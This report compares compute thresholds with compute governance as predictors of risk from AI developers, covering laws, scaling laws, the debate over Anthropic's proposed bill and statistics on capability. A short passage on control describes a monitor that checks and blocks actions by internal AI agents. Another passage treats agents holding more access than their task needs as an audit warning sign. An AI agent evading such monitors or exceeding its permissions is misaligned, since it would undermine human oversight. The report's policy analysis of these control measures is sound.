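# Compute thresholds and compute governance as predictors of risk from AI developers

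## Two measures of the risk an AI developer poses

Compute is the computing power that developers use to train, test and run AI models. Regulators identify risky developers mainly by how much compute they use. Since 2023, authorities in the United States and the European Union have attached legal duties to models trained with more than a set amount of computation. A rival view holds that how a developer handles its compute is a better guide to the risk it poses than how much it uses. Handling includes how the developer divides compute among purposes, what records it keeps, and who or what it allows to run a job.

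No published study appears to have compared the two measures on the same developers. The case for either one is based on indirect evidence, and much of it depends on what "compute", "risk" and "predict" mean.

### What regulators count

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) names three technical inputs to an AI model: data, algorithms and compute. Compute is the easiest to measure because it comes from physical chips, whose production a few companies dominate, whereas anyone can copy a dataset or an algorithm. But compute alone does not determine what a model can do, since better algorithms produce more capable models with the same chips.

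Training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) that go into producing one model. Each operation is a single arithmetic step, such as adding two numbers. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) warn against confusing a total of operations with a speed. An Nvidia A100 chip can perform 312 trillion operations per second, and a week at that rate comes to 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP.

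Developers usually estimate the total. The European Commission (2025), in guidelines on the EU's AI Act, gives one method that starts from the model's architecture and another that starts from the hardware. For most language models the first method comes down to a short formula:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the word fragments it learns from. Processing one token takes about 2 operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes roughly 4 more. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reports one of the Commission's examples, a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens. The formula gives 6 × 3.8 × 10⁹ × 3.3 × 10¹² ≈ 7.5 × 10²² FLOP, which matches the Commission's figure and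 is less than a hundredth of the EU threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP.

The hardware method multiplies the number of chips by their running time and the speed they actually reach. In another of the Commission's examples, 370,000 hours on Nvidia H100 chips yield 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP. That is about 490 trillion operations per second per chip, roughly half of the H100's rated peak for 16-bit arithmetic. According to *The case for more fine grained tracking of compute for AI*, an article on the Effective Altruism Forum, well-optimised workloads typically reach 35–50% of a chip's peak and poorly optimised ones as little as 10–20%, so the chips a developer holds are only a loose guide to the computation it performs.

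Experts disagree about which operations to count in the total. Heim and Koessler wanted to count only pre-training, the long first run on a large body of data, because later fine-tuning usually added about 1% and could happen repeatedly. A year later, Heim co-wrote *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. It recommends a broader count that by default includes all computation that directly contributes to updating the parameters of the released model.

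Either way, the count covers one model, while a developer's compute endowment is all the computing capacity it owns or rents at a given time. It has to include rented capacity because, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, cloud partners own virtually all the capacity that OpenAI and Anthropic use. Epoch AI, a research nonprofit, expresses this capacity in H100-equivalents, which convert different chips into a number of Nvidia H100s.

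The two quantities can differ widely. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, by Epoch AI's Josh You, puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023. Heim and Koessler estimated that a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP would cost about $70 million, assuming an optimistic rental price and counting only the final run. At that price, one quarter's spending would pay for more than a hundred such runs. Most of the endowment must go to other uses, such as serving customers and running experiments.

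Most legal thresholds apply to the training compute of a single model, such as 10²⁵ FLOP in the EU's AI Act and 10²⁶ FLOP in the 2023 US executive order. The US order also required reports on computing clusters above a certain speed, which Heim and Koessler treat as a separate kind of threshold, based on possessing hardware. A developer with a very large amount of compute could stay below a per-model threshold by training many mid-sized models.

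### How a developer handles its compute

Compute governance here means how a developer allocates, logs and controls its own compute. Sastry and colleagues use the term more broadly, to include government measures such as investment in domestic chip production, export controls and subsidised access for researchers. State compute policy is a better name for those measures, because a country can ration chips strictly while developers there keep no record of how they use them.

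Allocation is how a developer divides its compute among purposes. The division that matters most for risk is between capabilities research, which makes models more capable, and everything else. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) that in a sample week in July, safety work used about 6% of its compute for AI research and about 12% of the compute for research that AI itself carried out. The Indian Express' *Claude now leads a quarter of Anthropic's work on next-generation AI* reports that Anthropic counted work that advanced safety and capability equally as capability work, which lowers the safety share. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* relays Anthropic's caveat that some safety research needs people more than chips. For these reasons,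 a low safety share is weak evidence that a developer neglects safety.

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes the most detailed scheme for logging, or keeping records of, compute use, though no company is known to have adopted it in full. Each company would keep a database that accounts for every chip-hour it uses. An entry for a research job would list the job's owner, the type of chip, the time window, and the code and datasets involved. If an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks on its own) started the job, the entry would identify that agent. A company could add up the entries to produce a public statement. In the paper's invented example of such a statement, 64% of compute goes to capabilities research, 19% goes to serving customers, and 7% is idle.

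Control covers the limits on who or what may use the compute, and for what. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that about 30,000 agents were at work at any one time on Anthropic's main internal platform in August 2026, and that a monitor checked every action before it took effect. The monitor made more than a billion decisions that month and blocked about one action in 47,000. A second system reviewed activity afterward and flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week, of which about 50 reached a human. Anthropic supplied these figures itself, and the blocking rate is also hard to interpret because well-behaved agents and a lax monitor would both produce a low one.

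This is why there is interest in compute audits, in which outsiders check a developer's records of what its compute was used for and who or what used it. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) argues that auditors would have to verify the stock of chips as well as the records, since a developer could move forbidden work to chips the auditors don't know about.

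### Three parts of risk

The risk a developer poses depends on what its models could do, how likely its controls are to fail, and how many people a failure would reach. These factors roughly multiply, so a measure can capture one of them well and still be a poor measure of the overall risk. A model that could help someone build a weapon poses little risk while nobody can access it, and a weak model does little damage even if it is handled carelessly. Nobody has measured the factors well enough to calculate the overall risk by multiplying them.

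Compute is mainly evidence of what the models could do. Heim and Koessler argue that more training compute goes with lower loss (a model's error in predicting data), lower loss with greater capability, and greater capability with greater risk. They concede that none of these correlations is perfect and call compute "a very crude proxy for risk". If each of the three correlations were 0.8, and nothing else connected compute to risk, compute and risk would correlate at only 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.5. Erben and colleagues add that pre-training compute is less closely related to capability than it used to be, partly because newer models gain ability from computation they perform while answering.

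Compute is also indirectly related to how many people are exposed, since people use more capable models more widely and rely on them more. It is a weak indicator of whether controls will work. A large developer may be able to afford better security, but it may also run tens of thousands of agents that need monitoring.

An audit examines that middle part directly. Jobs without an owner, chips missing from the inventory and agents with more access than their task needs are signs that a developer does not know what is happening on its own machines. The allocation figures are also a rough guide to capability, since a developer that puts two-thirds of its compute into capabilities research will probably have stronger models next year. But some failures leave no trace in compute records, where a customer who commits fraud through an ordinary subscription looks like any other customer.

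Neither measure accounts for factors outside the developer. According to Heim and Koessler, the factors that affect risk regardless of the model include the number and skill of malicious actors and society's ability to absorb an attack.

### Filters and predictors

A first filter is a test that a regulator can easily apply to every developer to decide which ones to examine more closely. Predicting risk is harder, because it requires estimating how likely harm is and distinguishing among the developers that remain after filtering. Heim and Koessler defend compute thresholds only as an "initial filter", and say that later and better tests, such as evaluations of what a model can do, should determine which safeguards a developer needs. They compare the threshold to the EU's rule that online platforms with 45 million monthly users must assess their risks. Erben and colleagues also see a limited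 role for thresholds, which they think work best for identifying the 10 to 20 most advanced models.

Researchers disagree even about the modest use of compute thresholds. Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, finds that some favour them, some reject them as poor proxies, and some would accept them only alongside other measures. He describes a trade-off between how well a metric predicts risk and how much it costs to measure. He thinks regulators have neglected some options, including thresholds on properties of organisations, a category that would include audit results.

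A measure counts as a prediction only if it is taken before the outcome. It can still miss a developer that later has an incident, or flag one that does not. A second measure is worth collecting only if it helps the regulator predict incidents better than the first measure alone.

In an invented example, 10 of 100 developers are above a compute threshold. Over some period, six developers have one serious incident each, and five of those six are above the threshold. Before the period began, auditors had inspected the 10 developers above the threshold and judged that five had weak controls and five had strong ones. Four of the five incidents above the threshold happen at developers with weak controls.

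| Group | Developers | Serious incidents | Share with an incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below the threshold | 90 | 1 | about 1% |
| Above the threshold | 10 | 5 | 50% |
| Above, weak controls | 5 | 4 | 80% |
| Above, strong controls | 5 | 1 | 20% |

The threshold predicts incidents very well here. It separates a group with a 50% incident rate from one with a rate of about 1%, and it misses one incident in six. Its weakness is false alarms, since half of the developers it catches have no incident. Within the group it catches, the audit separates developers with an 80% incident rate from those with a 20% rate. A regulator who supervised only the five weak developers would cut the false alarms from five to one, but would miss two incidents instead of one.

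The audit predicts incidents this well partly because it covered only developers above the compute threshold, and bad record-keeping is mostly harmless at a company with small models. If auditors had inspected all 100 developers and found weak controls at half of the 90 small ones as well, they would have labelled 50 developers weak. At most five of those would have had an incident, a rate of 10% or less.

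Size runs into the opposite problem once the comparison covers only large developers. All 10 are above the threshold, so the threshold gives the same answer for each. Using their exact compute would help only a little, because the differences among them are small beside the gap between them and everyone else. Statisticians call this restriction of range. If a measure correlates with an outcome at r in the full population, and its spread in a selected group is a fraction u of its full spread, the correlation within the group falls to

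r′ = r × u / √(1 − r² + r² × u²)

provided that the relationship is a straight line with even scatter. With r at 0.7 and u at 0.2, r′ is about 0.19. Compute would matter exactly as much as before in such a case, since a large developer that cut its training runs a thousandfold would still become much safer. A weak correlation among the largest developers is therefore poor evidence against a threshold that sorts large from small.

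Small numbers are a harder problem. If the audit's labels were random, at least four of the five incidents would still fall in the weak group about 10% of the time. By contrast, five or more of the six incidents would fall above the threshold by chance only about twice in 100,000 tries. The real world has perhaps one or two dozen developers at the top, so a handful of incidents among them is only weak evidence for or against an audit.

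Predicting risk is also easier than explaining it. A developer that has just had an incident may tighten its controls, and strong controls would then be correlated with a bad history. Controls in that case are endogenous, meaning that the outcome being explained has helped to determine them, so the correlation does not show cause. A correlation is still enough for a filter, which only has to predict risk. But a regulator who makes developers keep better logs will reduce risk only if the logs themselves make a difference.

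The direct evidence on the two measures consists of statutes, statistics on compute and capability, the AI incidents of 2026, and published designs for compute audits. The rest of the evidence is by analogy. It comes from research on the resource curse (the claim that countries rich in oil or minerals tend to grow more slowly or have worse government), research on institutions that constrain how a resource is used, such as courts, budgets and auditors, and field experiments and firm studies on audits and controls.

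## Compute thresholds in law

Statutes show what lawmakers expect a compute threshold to do, but not whether it works, because a legislature can choose a number without testing it against any record of harm. The table covers the EU's AI Act, legislation from three American states, and Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in October 2023.

| Law | Trigger | Duties | Status in December 2026 | Who can change the number |
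|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ FLOP creates a presumption of systemic risk; the Commission can also designate models below the line | Notify the Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, secure the model and its hardware | In force; these duties have applied since August 2025 | The Commission, by delegated act |
| California SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ operations; heavier duties above $500 million in annual revenue | All developers above the line: transparency reports, incident reports, whistleblower protection. Large developers: also a published safety framework and risk assessments | In force since January 2026 | The legislature, with yearly advice from a state department from 2027 |
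| New York RAISE Act | More than 10²⁶ operations; heaviest duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Safety frameworks, transparency reports, incident reports | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | The legislature |
| Illinois SB 315 | More than 10²⁶ operations; a revenue test for the heaviest duties | The same kinds of duty as in California and New York, plus outside audits | The legislature passed it in 2026 and the governor said he would sign it | The legislature |
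| US Executive Order 14110 | More than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Notify the government of training plans, report on the security of model weights, share the results of safety tests | President Trump revoked it in January 2025 | The Secretary of Commerce, while it was in force |

The two oldest instruments use compute as a proxy for what a model can do. The EU's category covers models with "high-impact capabilities", and a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to have them. The executive order targeted models that could help non-experts make weapons, enable powerful cyberattacks or evade human control. Its 10²⁶ figure was meant to apply only until the Commerce Department wrote a better technical definition.

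The EU threshold creates only a presumption of systemic risk, which the Commission can depart from in either direction. A developer whose model passes the threshold must notify the Commission within two weeks, and can argue in the same notification that the model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. If the Commission disagrees, the duties apply. The Commission can also designate a model that used less compute, after considering factors such as its benchmark results, the quality of its training data and its number of business users. The state laws have no equivalent of either step, so they cover a model trained with 1.1 × 10²⁶ operations but not one trained with 9 × 10²⁵, regardless of how dangerous either model turns out to be.

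California's legislature seems to have known this, since it wrote in the findings at the start of SB 53 that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risk and need further legislation. Other states have followed the same design. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds signs of a consensus around published safety frameworks and lists bills in Michigan and Massachusetts alongside the three in the table. Illinois's SB 315 goes further than the other two bills in the table by adding audits of whether companies comply with their own safety policies, according to Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring*.

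The laws use compute to decide which developers have duties, but many of those duties concern how the developers behave, including whether they secure their weights (the trained parameters, which anyone who steals them can run), report incidents and follow a published plan. None of the duties in the table amounts to a compute audit.

The last column of the table, which shows how each threshold can be updated, may matter as much as the first. The European Commission can change the EU's threshold without amending the statute by issuing a delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object. The American states need a new law each time. LawAI, a legal research institute, warned California's policy advisers that provisions for updating thresholds tend to drop out of bills unless somebody champions them, and that the resulting failures are predictable.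 A threshold can go wrong by covering models that have proved harmless or by missing new ones that are dangerous with less compute, and LawAI thinks both could happen to the same threshold.

### The case for compute as a first filter

The fullest defences of thresholds come from Heim and Koessler and from *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, by Pistillo and colleagues. Heim co-wrote both, so they are not quite independent. Both argue that estimates of risk, tests of a model's capabilities and counts of users would all track danger better than compute does, but that a regulator cannot easily get any of them when it has to decide which developers to look at.

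A developer can estimate a model's training compute before the run begins, because it has to plan and pay for the run in advance. Capability tests, by contrast, require a finished or nearly finished model, and user counts require a released one. Training compute is also easy to calculate. Outsiders can check it, because a cloud company knows roughly how much computation a customer has bought and can confirm the figure without revealing anything about the model's design.

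Heim and Koessler add that the measure is hard to evade. A developer that cuts its training compute to stay below the threshold will generally get a weaker model, which is what the regulator wanted. This holds only for a given training method, because a developer can get a stronger model from the same training compute by training it on the outputs of a larger model (distillation) or by letting it compute for longer while it answers. LawAI names both as reasons why models below a threshold may come to deserve attention.

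Whether a compute threshold spares small firms depends heavily on where it is set. Pistillo and colleagues say that a threshold avoids burdening small companies, universities and individual researchers because cutting-edge models cost millions of dollars to train. At the price Heim and Koessler assumed, a final training run of 10²⁵ FLOP would cost about $7 million. Few university departments can spend that on one experiment, but many venture-backed startups can. The higher American threshold protects small firms much better than the European one, though falling prices weaken the protection in both places.

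Heim and Koessler would use a compute threshold as a filter to let regulators see what is being built and to make companies put enough resources into understanding the risks. They would also allow precautionary safeguards above the threshold, provided that a developer can drop them once tests show they are unnecessary. Pistillo and colleagues suggest that courts could also treat a large training run as evidence that a developer should have foreseen harm.

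A compute threshold works as a filter only if dangerous models rarely fall below it and the duties it triggers are light enough to impose on some harmless models. Heavier duties need a better justification, so the state laws add a revenue test before imposing them.

### Hooker, Cohere and the California report

Sara Hooker's *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) is the best-known criticism of compute thresholds. At the time, Hooker led the research laboratory of Cohere, a company that builds language models for businesses, and the laboratory made the same case to policymakers in a primer. She argues that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changing fast, partly because newer small models keep outperforming older large ones. She also doubts that anyone can predict which abilities will appear at a given scale, and so thinks a threshold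 fixed in advance has little basis. She concludes that thresholds as governments have implemented them are shortsighted and likely to fail, and prefers thresholds that are adjusted as the field changes and combined with other indicators of risk.

Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker raises relevant challenges but misdescribes the purpose of thresholds and how existing laws use them. Their reply is effective against the objection that compute predicts risk poorly, since the EU and US rules mostly used it to trigger notification and testing. It is less effective against the objection that a fixed number goes out of date, because an outdated filter misses models it should catch even if nobody treats it as a prediction.

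The statutes recognize that a compute threshold can go out of date, and that it is not obvious whether it should then be raised or lowered. One reason to lower it is that better algorithms reduce the compute a model needs. Pistillo and colleagues cite research that finds algorithmic improvements have the same effect as doubling compute every nine months. At that rate, a model that needed 10²⁵ FLOP at the end of 2023 would need a sixteenth as much three years later, or about 6 × 10²³. But the same progress also brings more developers, including smaller ones, above any given threshold, and experience may show that models just above it are harmless. Both are reasons to raise it. A regulator concerned with a fixed level of danger would lower its threshold over time, while one concerned with the most advanced models would raise it. It is not clear from the statutes which of these purposes their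 thresholds are meant to serve.

Governor Gavin Newsom raised a version of Hooker's objection in September 2024, when he vetoed SB 1047, an earlier California bill with a 10²⁶ threshold. He wrote that regulating only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller specialised models might be equally dangerous. He then appointed an expert group, which published the *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025. The report found training compute the most attractive of the thresholds based on a model's cost, but concluded that for most purposes policymakers should combine it with other measures. The group was also wary of generic company-size tests, since a small company can build a powerful model.

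SB 53, which Newsom signed that September, kept the 10²⁶ threshold and added a revenue test. This follows the report's advice to combine measures, although the report expressed doubts about measures of this kind. The revenue test does not address Newsom's worry about small models, because it reduces the number of developers with heavy duties and cannot add developers below the compute threshold.

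### How many models each line captures

A fixed compute threshold covers more models every year. Heim and Koessler estimate that the compute used in the largest training runs grows about fourfold a year. If that continues, the largest run will grow tenfold in about 20 months and a hundredfold in a little over three years. A threshold set at the level of the largest models would therefore apply to mid-sized models within one legislative term.

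Epoch AI had identified more than 30 publicly announced models above 10²⁵ FLOP by mid-2025. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts 103 to 306 models above that threshold by the end of 2028, and 45 to 148 above 10²⁶ FLOP, with 90% confidence in each range. *How Many AI Models Will Exceed Compute Thresholds?* (Epoch AI, 2025) forecasts about 10 models above 10²⁶ FLOP by 2026 and more than 200 by 2030.

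By 2028, the EU threshold will cover at least five times as many models as the 10 to 20 that Erben and colleagues wanted thresholds to pick out, even at the low end of Kumar and Manning's range. This comparison is slightly unfair because the range is a running total that includes old models few people still use. It also counts models rather than developers, and a developer with ten models above the threshold can write one safety framework for all of them. Still, a regulator would have a lot of sorting to do with 200 models above the threshold.

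Kumar and Manning also tested a moving threshold, which covers any model trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest run so far. Their median forecast is 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028, with little or no upward trend. The moving threshold is close to what Hooker recommends, and the forecast is close to the number that Erben and colleagues wanted. However, a model whose ability hasn't changed drops out of regulation once someone else trains a much bigger one. A moving threshold also makes a developer's duties depend on its competitors' training runs, which competitors often keep secret.

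### Triggers based on the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) proposed regulating large AI developers as companies in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, published by the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. Instead of a compute threshold, the trigger could be, for example, a company's yearly spending on AI research and development, with $1 billion as an illustrative figure. Much of the risk they have in mind comes from activities that aren't tied to any single model, such as how a developer secures its weights and how it uses models internally before release.

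A threshold based on a developer's annual spending avoids several problems with per-model compute thresholds. A developer cannot escape it by training many mid-sized models, and regulators do not have to decide which operations count towards a compute total. Startups remain exempt even when they can afford large training runs. The threshold also needs less frequent revision as algorithms improve, because a billion dollars a year is a large budget regardless of what it buys.

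A trigger based on research spending still measures a developer's resources. Research spending at a frontier developer goes largely on chips, so the trigger is closer to a measure of how much compute the developer has than of how it handles that compute. It does not distinguish a careful company from a careless one of the same size, and it does not cover a small company with a dangerous model.

Revenue alone is a worse test, because an AI laboratory can raise billions from investors before it sells anything. The Great American AI Act, a 2026 federal draft, has this problem. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the draft applies a revenue threshold to all "frontier developers", whereas California applies one only to the heavier duties. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, an earlier commentary on the federal bills, objected that a rich laboratory without revenue could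 train frontier models and have no duties under the draft.

The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Trahan and Obernolte introduced in the House in July 2026, closes most of the gap with three tiers. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* describes them as follows:

- Any developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations owes transparency reports and incident reports.
- A "large" developer, with $50 million in revenue plus $1 billion in AI development spending over 36 months, must also publish a safety framework, register and undergo a yearly audit.
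- A "very large" developer, at $5 billion and $10 billion, must also retain a licensed outside body for continuing assessment. About five companies qualify.

A laboratory with no revenue would still fall into at least the bottom tier. *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), in the text from Rep. Trahan's office, defines spending broadly, covering money for training, modification, security and evaluation, however a company accounts for it. A developer therefore cannot drop a tier by recording chips as a long-term asset. Money spent on safety testing also counts towards triggering the heavier duties, which is slightly odd.

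### The dispute over Anthropic's proposed line

Anthropic has proposed company-based triggers since 2025, when *The Need for Transparency in Frontier AI* suggested thresholds of $100 million in annual revenue or $1 billion in research or capital spending. The company's *Advanced AI Framework* (June 2026) would impose duties only on developers of models that take more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train, and only if those developers either earn more than $500 million a year from AI, adjusted for inflation, or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. A government agency would review the criteria at least once a year. The Next Web judged in *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* that only a small number of developers would qualify.

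On 16 October 2026 Politico reported that Anthropic had shared a draft bill with members of Congress. Under the draft, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, developers would test their models, publish the findings and submit to independent evaluators, and the Commerce Department could ask a federal judge to halt a model that posed an imminent risk of very large harm.

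David Sacks objected the next day. He is a venture capitalist who served as the Trump administration's AI adviser and later chaired the President's council on science and technology. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he asked on X whether 10²⁵ FLOP was still the frontier. He wrote that some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that as written it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". On 30 November he criticised the threshold again. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), leading models now take about 10²⁷ FLOP, a hundred times the proposed threshold, and Sacks argued that well-funded laboratories could absorb compliance costs more easily than small ones.

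He is right about the distance. A hundredfold gap is about what growth of four times a year would produce since 2023, when 10²⁵ was close to the frontier. Whether startups would bear the cost depends on the second test. Four invented developers show the difference, assuming for the EU column that each releases its model there:

| Developer | 10²⁵ FLOP alone, as in the EU | California SB 53 | Anthropic's June framework |
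|---|---|---|---|
| Startup: 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, $20 million revenue, $50 million research | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Laboratory without sales: 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, $2 billion research | Covered | Lighter duties | Covered |
| Software firm: 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, $1 billion AI revenue | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Frontier company: 10²⁷ FLOP, $20 billion revenue | Covered | All duties | Covered |

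Sacks's objection holds against the first column but not the last. The framework would cover fewer startups than the EU does, and it would place full duties on the wealthy laboratory that has only lighter duties under California's revenue test.

It is less clear which column describes the draft bill. An Anthropic spokesperson told Reuters that the bill represents the framework's proposals, which suggests that the bill keeps the size test. But Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a law firm's summary, attributes the test to the June framework and says only that the bill applies to "covered developers". EconoTimes reports Sacks's concern for smaller developers but mentions no revenue or spending test. Whether the bill would burden startups or exempt them remains unproven until its definition of a covered developer is known.

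If the size test applies, the choice between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ matters much less than one would expect from the dispute. The lower threshold would add only large companies whose biggest model falls between the two figures. Sacks's "eventually" is partly right, because more companies will earn $500 million from AI as the market grows, and that figure rises only with inflation. But "most of Silicon Valley" is an exaggeration, because most startups build on other companies' models and never train one this large. Without the size test, Sacks has a strong case, because a startup could cross the threshold with a training run costing a few million dollars and would then need outside evaluators and a published safety plan.

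In October 2025, The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"* reported the charge by the advisor, David Sacks, that Anthropic was using fear to obtain rules that would damage startups. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, answered that simple rules with thresholds to protect startups could benefit the whole industry. In August 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied to similar charges that whether regulation leads to capture depends on its content. Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the company tries "very hard to make proposals that disadvantage (slow down) frontier AI companies". He has also cited the $500 million revenue tests in California and New York as protection for small laboratories, although Lawfare notes that startups dispute this.

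Both sides have money at stake. Sacks co-founded the investment firm Craft Ventures. He and the firm say they have sold large parts of their AI holdings, but Gizmodo's *Trump AI Czar Is Trying to Take Down Anthropic* reports that in 2025 Craft funded an AI startup that builds tools for federal contractors. Cheap models from small developers put pressure on the prices Anthropic can charge, so a rule that raised those developers' costs would help Anthropic. The company spent more on lobbying Congress in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, according to Mother Jones' *Anthropic's AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026).

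Anthropic may have a clearer interest in the draft bill's limits on government power than in its effects on startups. CNA reports that the government forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June 2026. The bill would bar every federal body except the Commerce Department from suspending a model, and would override some state laws. In *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, the newsletter writer thezvi accuses the company of putting its business interests ahead of safety on these points. Ramakrishnan, who co-wrote the 2025 proposal for company-based triggers, called the bill "astonishingly bad".

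Amodei asked for further rules on 30 November. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) lists five proposed rules, including risk assessments for internal training and a power to block training when a model's capabilities pass certain limits without matching progress on safeguards. He also wanted states to be able to set stricter rules than the federal minimum. A limit on capabilities would make the compute threshold less important, since the threshold would determine only who has to take the tests.

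The draft bill's greatest weakness may be how hard its compute threshold is to revise. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, whose comments thezvi reproduces, thinks the draft is "pretty reasonable" overall but finds its rulemaking powers "almost nonexistent" compared with those of the FRONTIER Act. The June framework promised a yearly review of who is covered. Without a regulator that can act on such a review, the threshold, already a hundred times below the compute used in the largest training runs, would stay the same until Congress passed another law.

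## Statistical evidence on compute, capability and risk

A threshold that stays fixed for years is useful only while training compute remains a good guide to what a model can do. Heim and Koessler's case for compute depends on compute correlating with loss, loss with capability, and capability with risk. Researchers have measured the correlation between compute and loss very well, but they have hardly measured the one between capability and risk. Most of the recent argument is about the correlation between loss and capability.

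### Scaling laws

A scaling law is an equation, fitted to many training runs, that predicts a model's loss from the resources that went into it. Jared Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, and colleagues published the best-known early version in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind revised it in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022):

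L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited data, because no model can predict text perfectly. The other two terms shrink as the developer adds parameters or data. Hoffmann and colleagues put α at about 0.34 and β at about 0.28.

Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so a developer with a fixed budget has to trade model size (N) against training data (D). With the best trade, the avoidable loss (the part above E) is proportional to compute raised to the power −αβ/(α + β), which is about −0.15. Ten times as much compute therefore removes about 30% of the avoidable loss. In 2024, Besiroglu and colleagues found mistakes in the original fit, and their exponents would make the reduction about 34%.

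The equation holds only within a single training recipe. Better data or a better architecture changes the constants, so two developers with equal compute can get different losses. Within a recipe, the equation works well enough that developers use small training runs to forecast the loss of large ones. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) still calls loss an excellent research tool for this purpose.

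Outsiders could rarely see these curves at the leading companies until November 2026, when Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's curves in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. He measures loss as log-perplexity, the average negative logarithm of the probability that a model gave to the correct next token. On a body of OpenAI's own code, loss fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4 and about 0.76 for a recent model. If these are natural logarithms, the typical probability of the correct token rose from 37% to 47%. Pachocki says that the recent model, despite this seemingly small gain, began to resolve open problems in mathematics.

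He also says that nobody could have known beforehand which abilities would appear at which loss. This is close to Hooker's objection to thresholds, even though he himself wants a limit based on a very similar quantity.

### How closely compute tracks capability

Compute predicts broad ability much better than it predicts any particular ability. In *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2024), David Owen of Epoch AI extrapolated test scores across a tenfold increase in training compute. His forecasts were off by about 6 percentage points for the average score on a set of hard tasks and by about 18 for individual tasks. This gap matters because regulators mostly worry about individual abilities, such as finding flaws in software.

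Developers also differ in how much capability they get from the same compute. *Observational Scaling Laws* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) found that a general capability score rises almost in a straight line with the logarithm of compute within one family of models, but the score at a given amount of compute differs between families.

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into a single score. No one can say with much confidence how tightly it follows training compute among the newest models, because developers keep the compute figures secret. Kaplan's post offers a partial substitute. He compared pre-training loss with Anthropic's internal version of the index, and IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports these values for four OpenAI models:

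| Model | Pre-training loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

Across these four models, the correlation between loss and score is about 0.08, which is close to zero. Three versions of Claude Sonnet show the same pattern, with almost equal losses but scores of 130, 133 and 140.

This is weaker evidence against the link than it looks. The losses in the table span less than 0.03, while OpenAI's full curve spans more than 0.2, so the restriction of range described earlier would hide most of any relationship. GPT-3.5 and the model at 0.76 clearly differ greatly in ability. But within the narrow band, ranking the models by loss gives the wrong order. A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, even though o3 scores 12 points higher.

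A compute threshold can miss a model that is more capable than one it covers. Epoch AI concluded in *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) that OpenAI probably trained GPT-5, the later and stronger model, with less compute by starting from a smaller base model and concentrating on post-training. OpenAI has not published either model's training compute, so this is an outside estimate. If it is right, a threshold set between the two totals would have covered GPT-4.5 but not GPT-5.

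### Why the link has loosened

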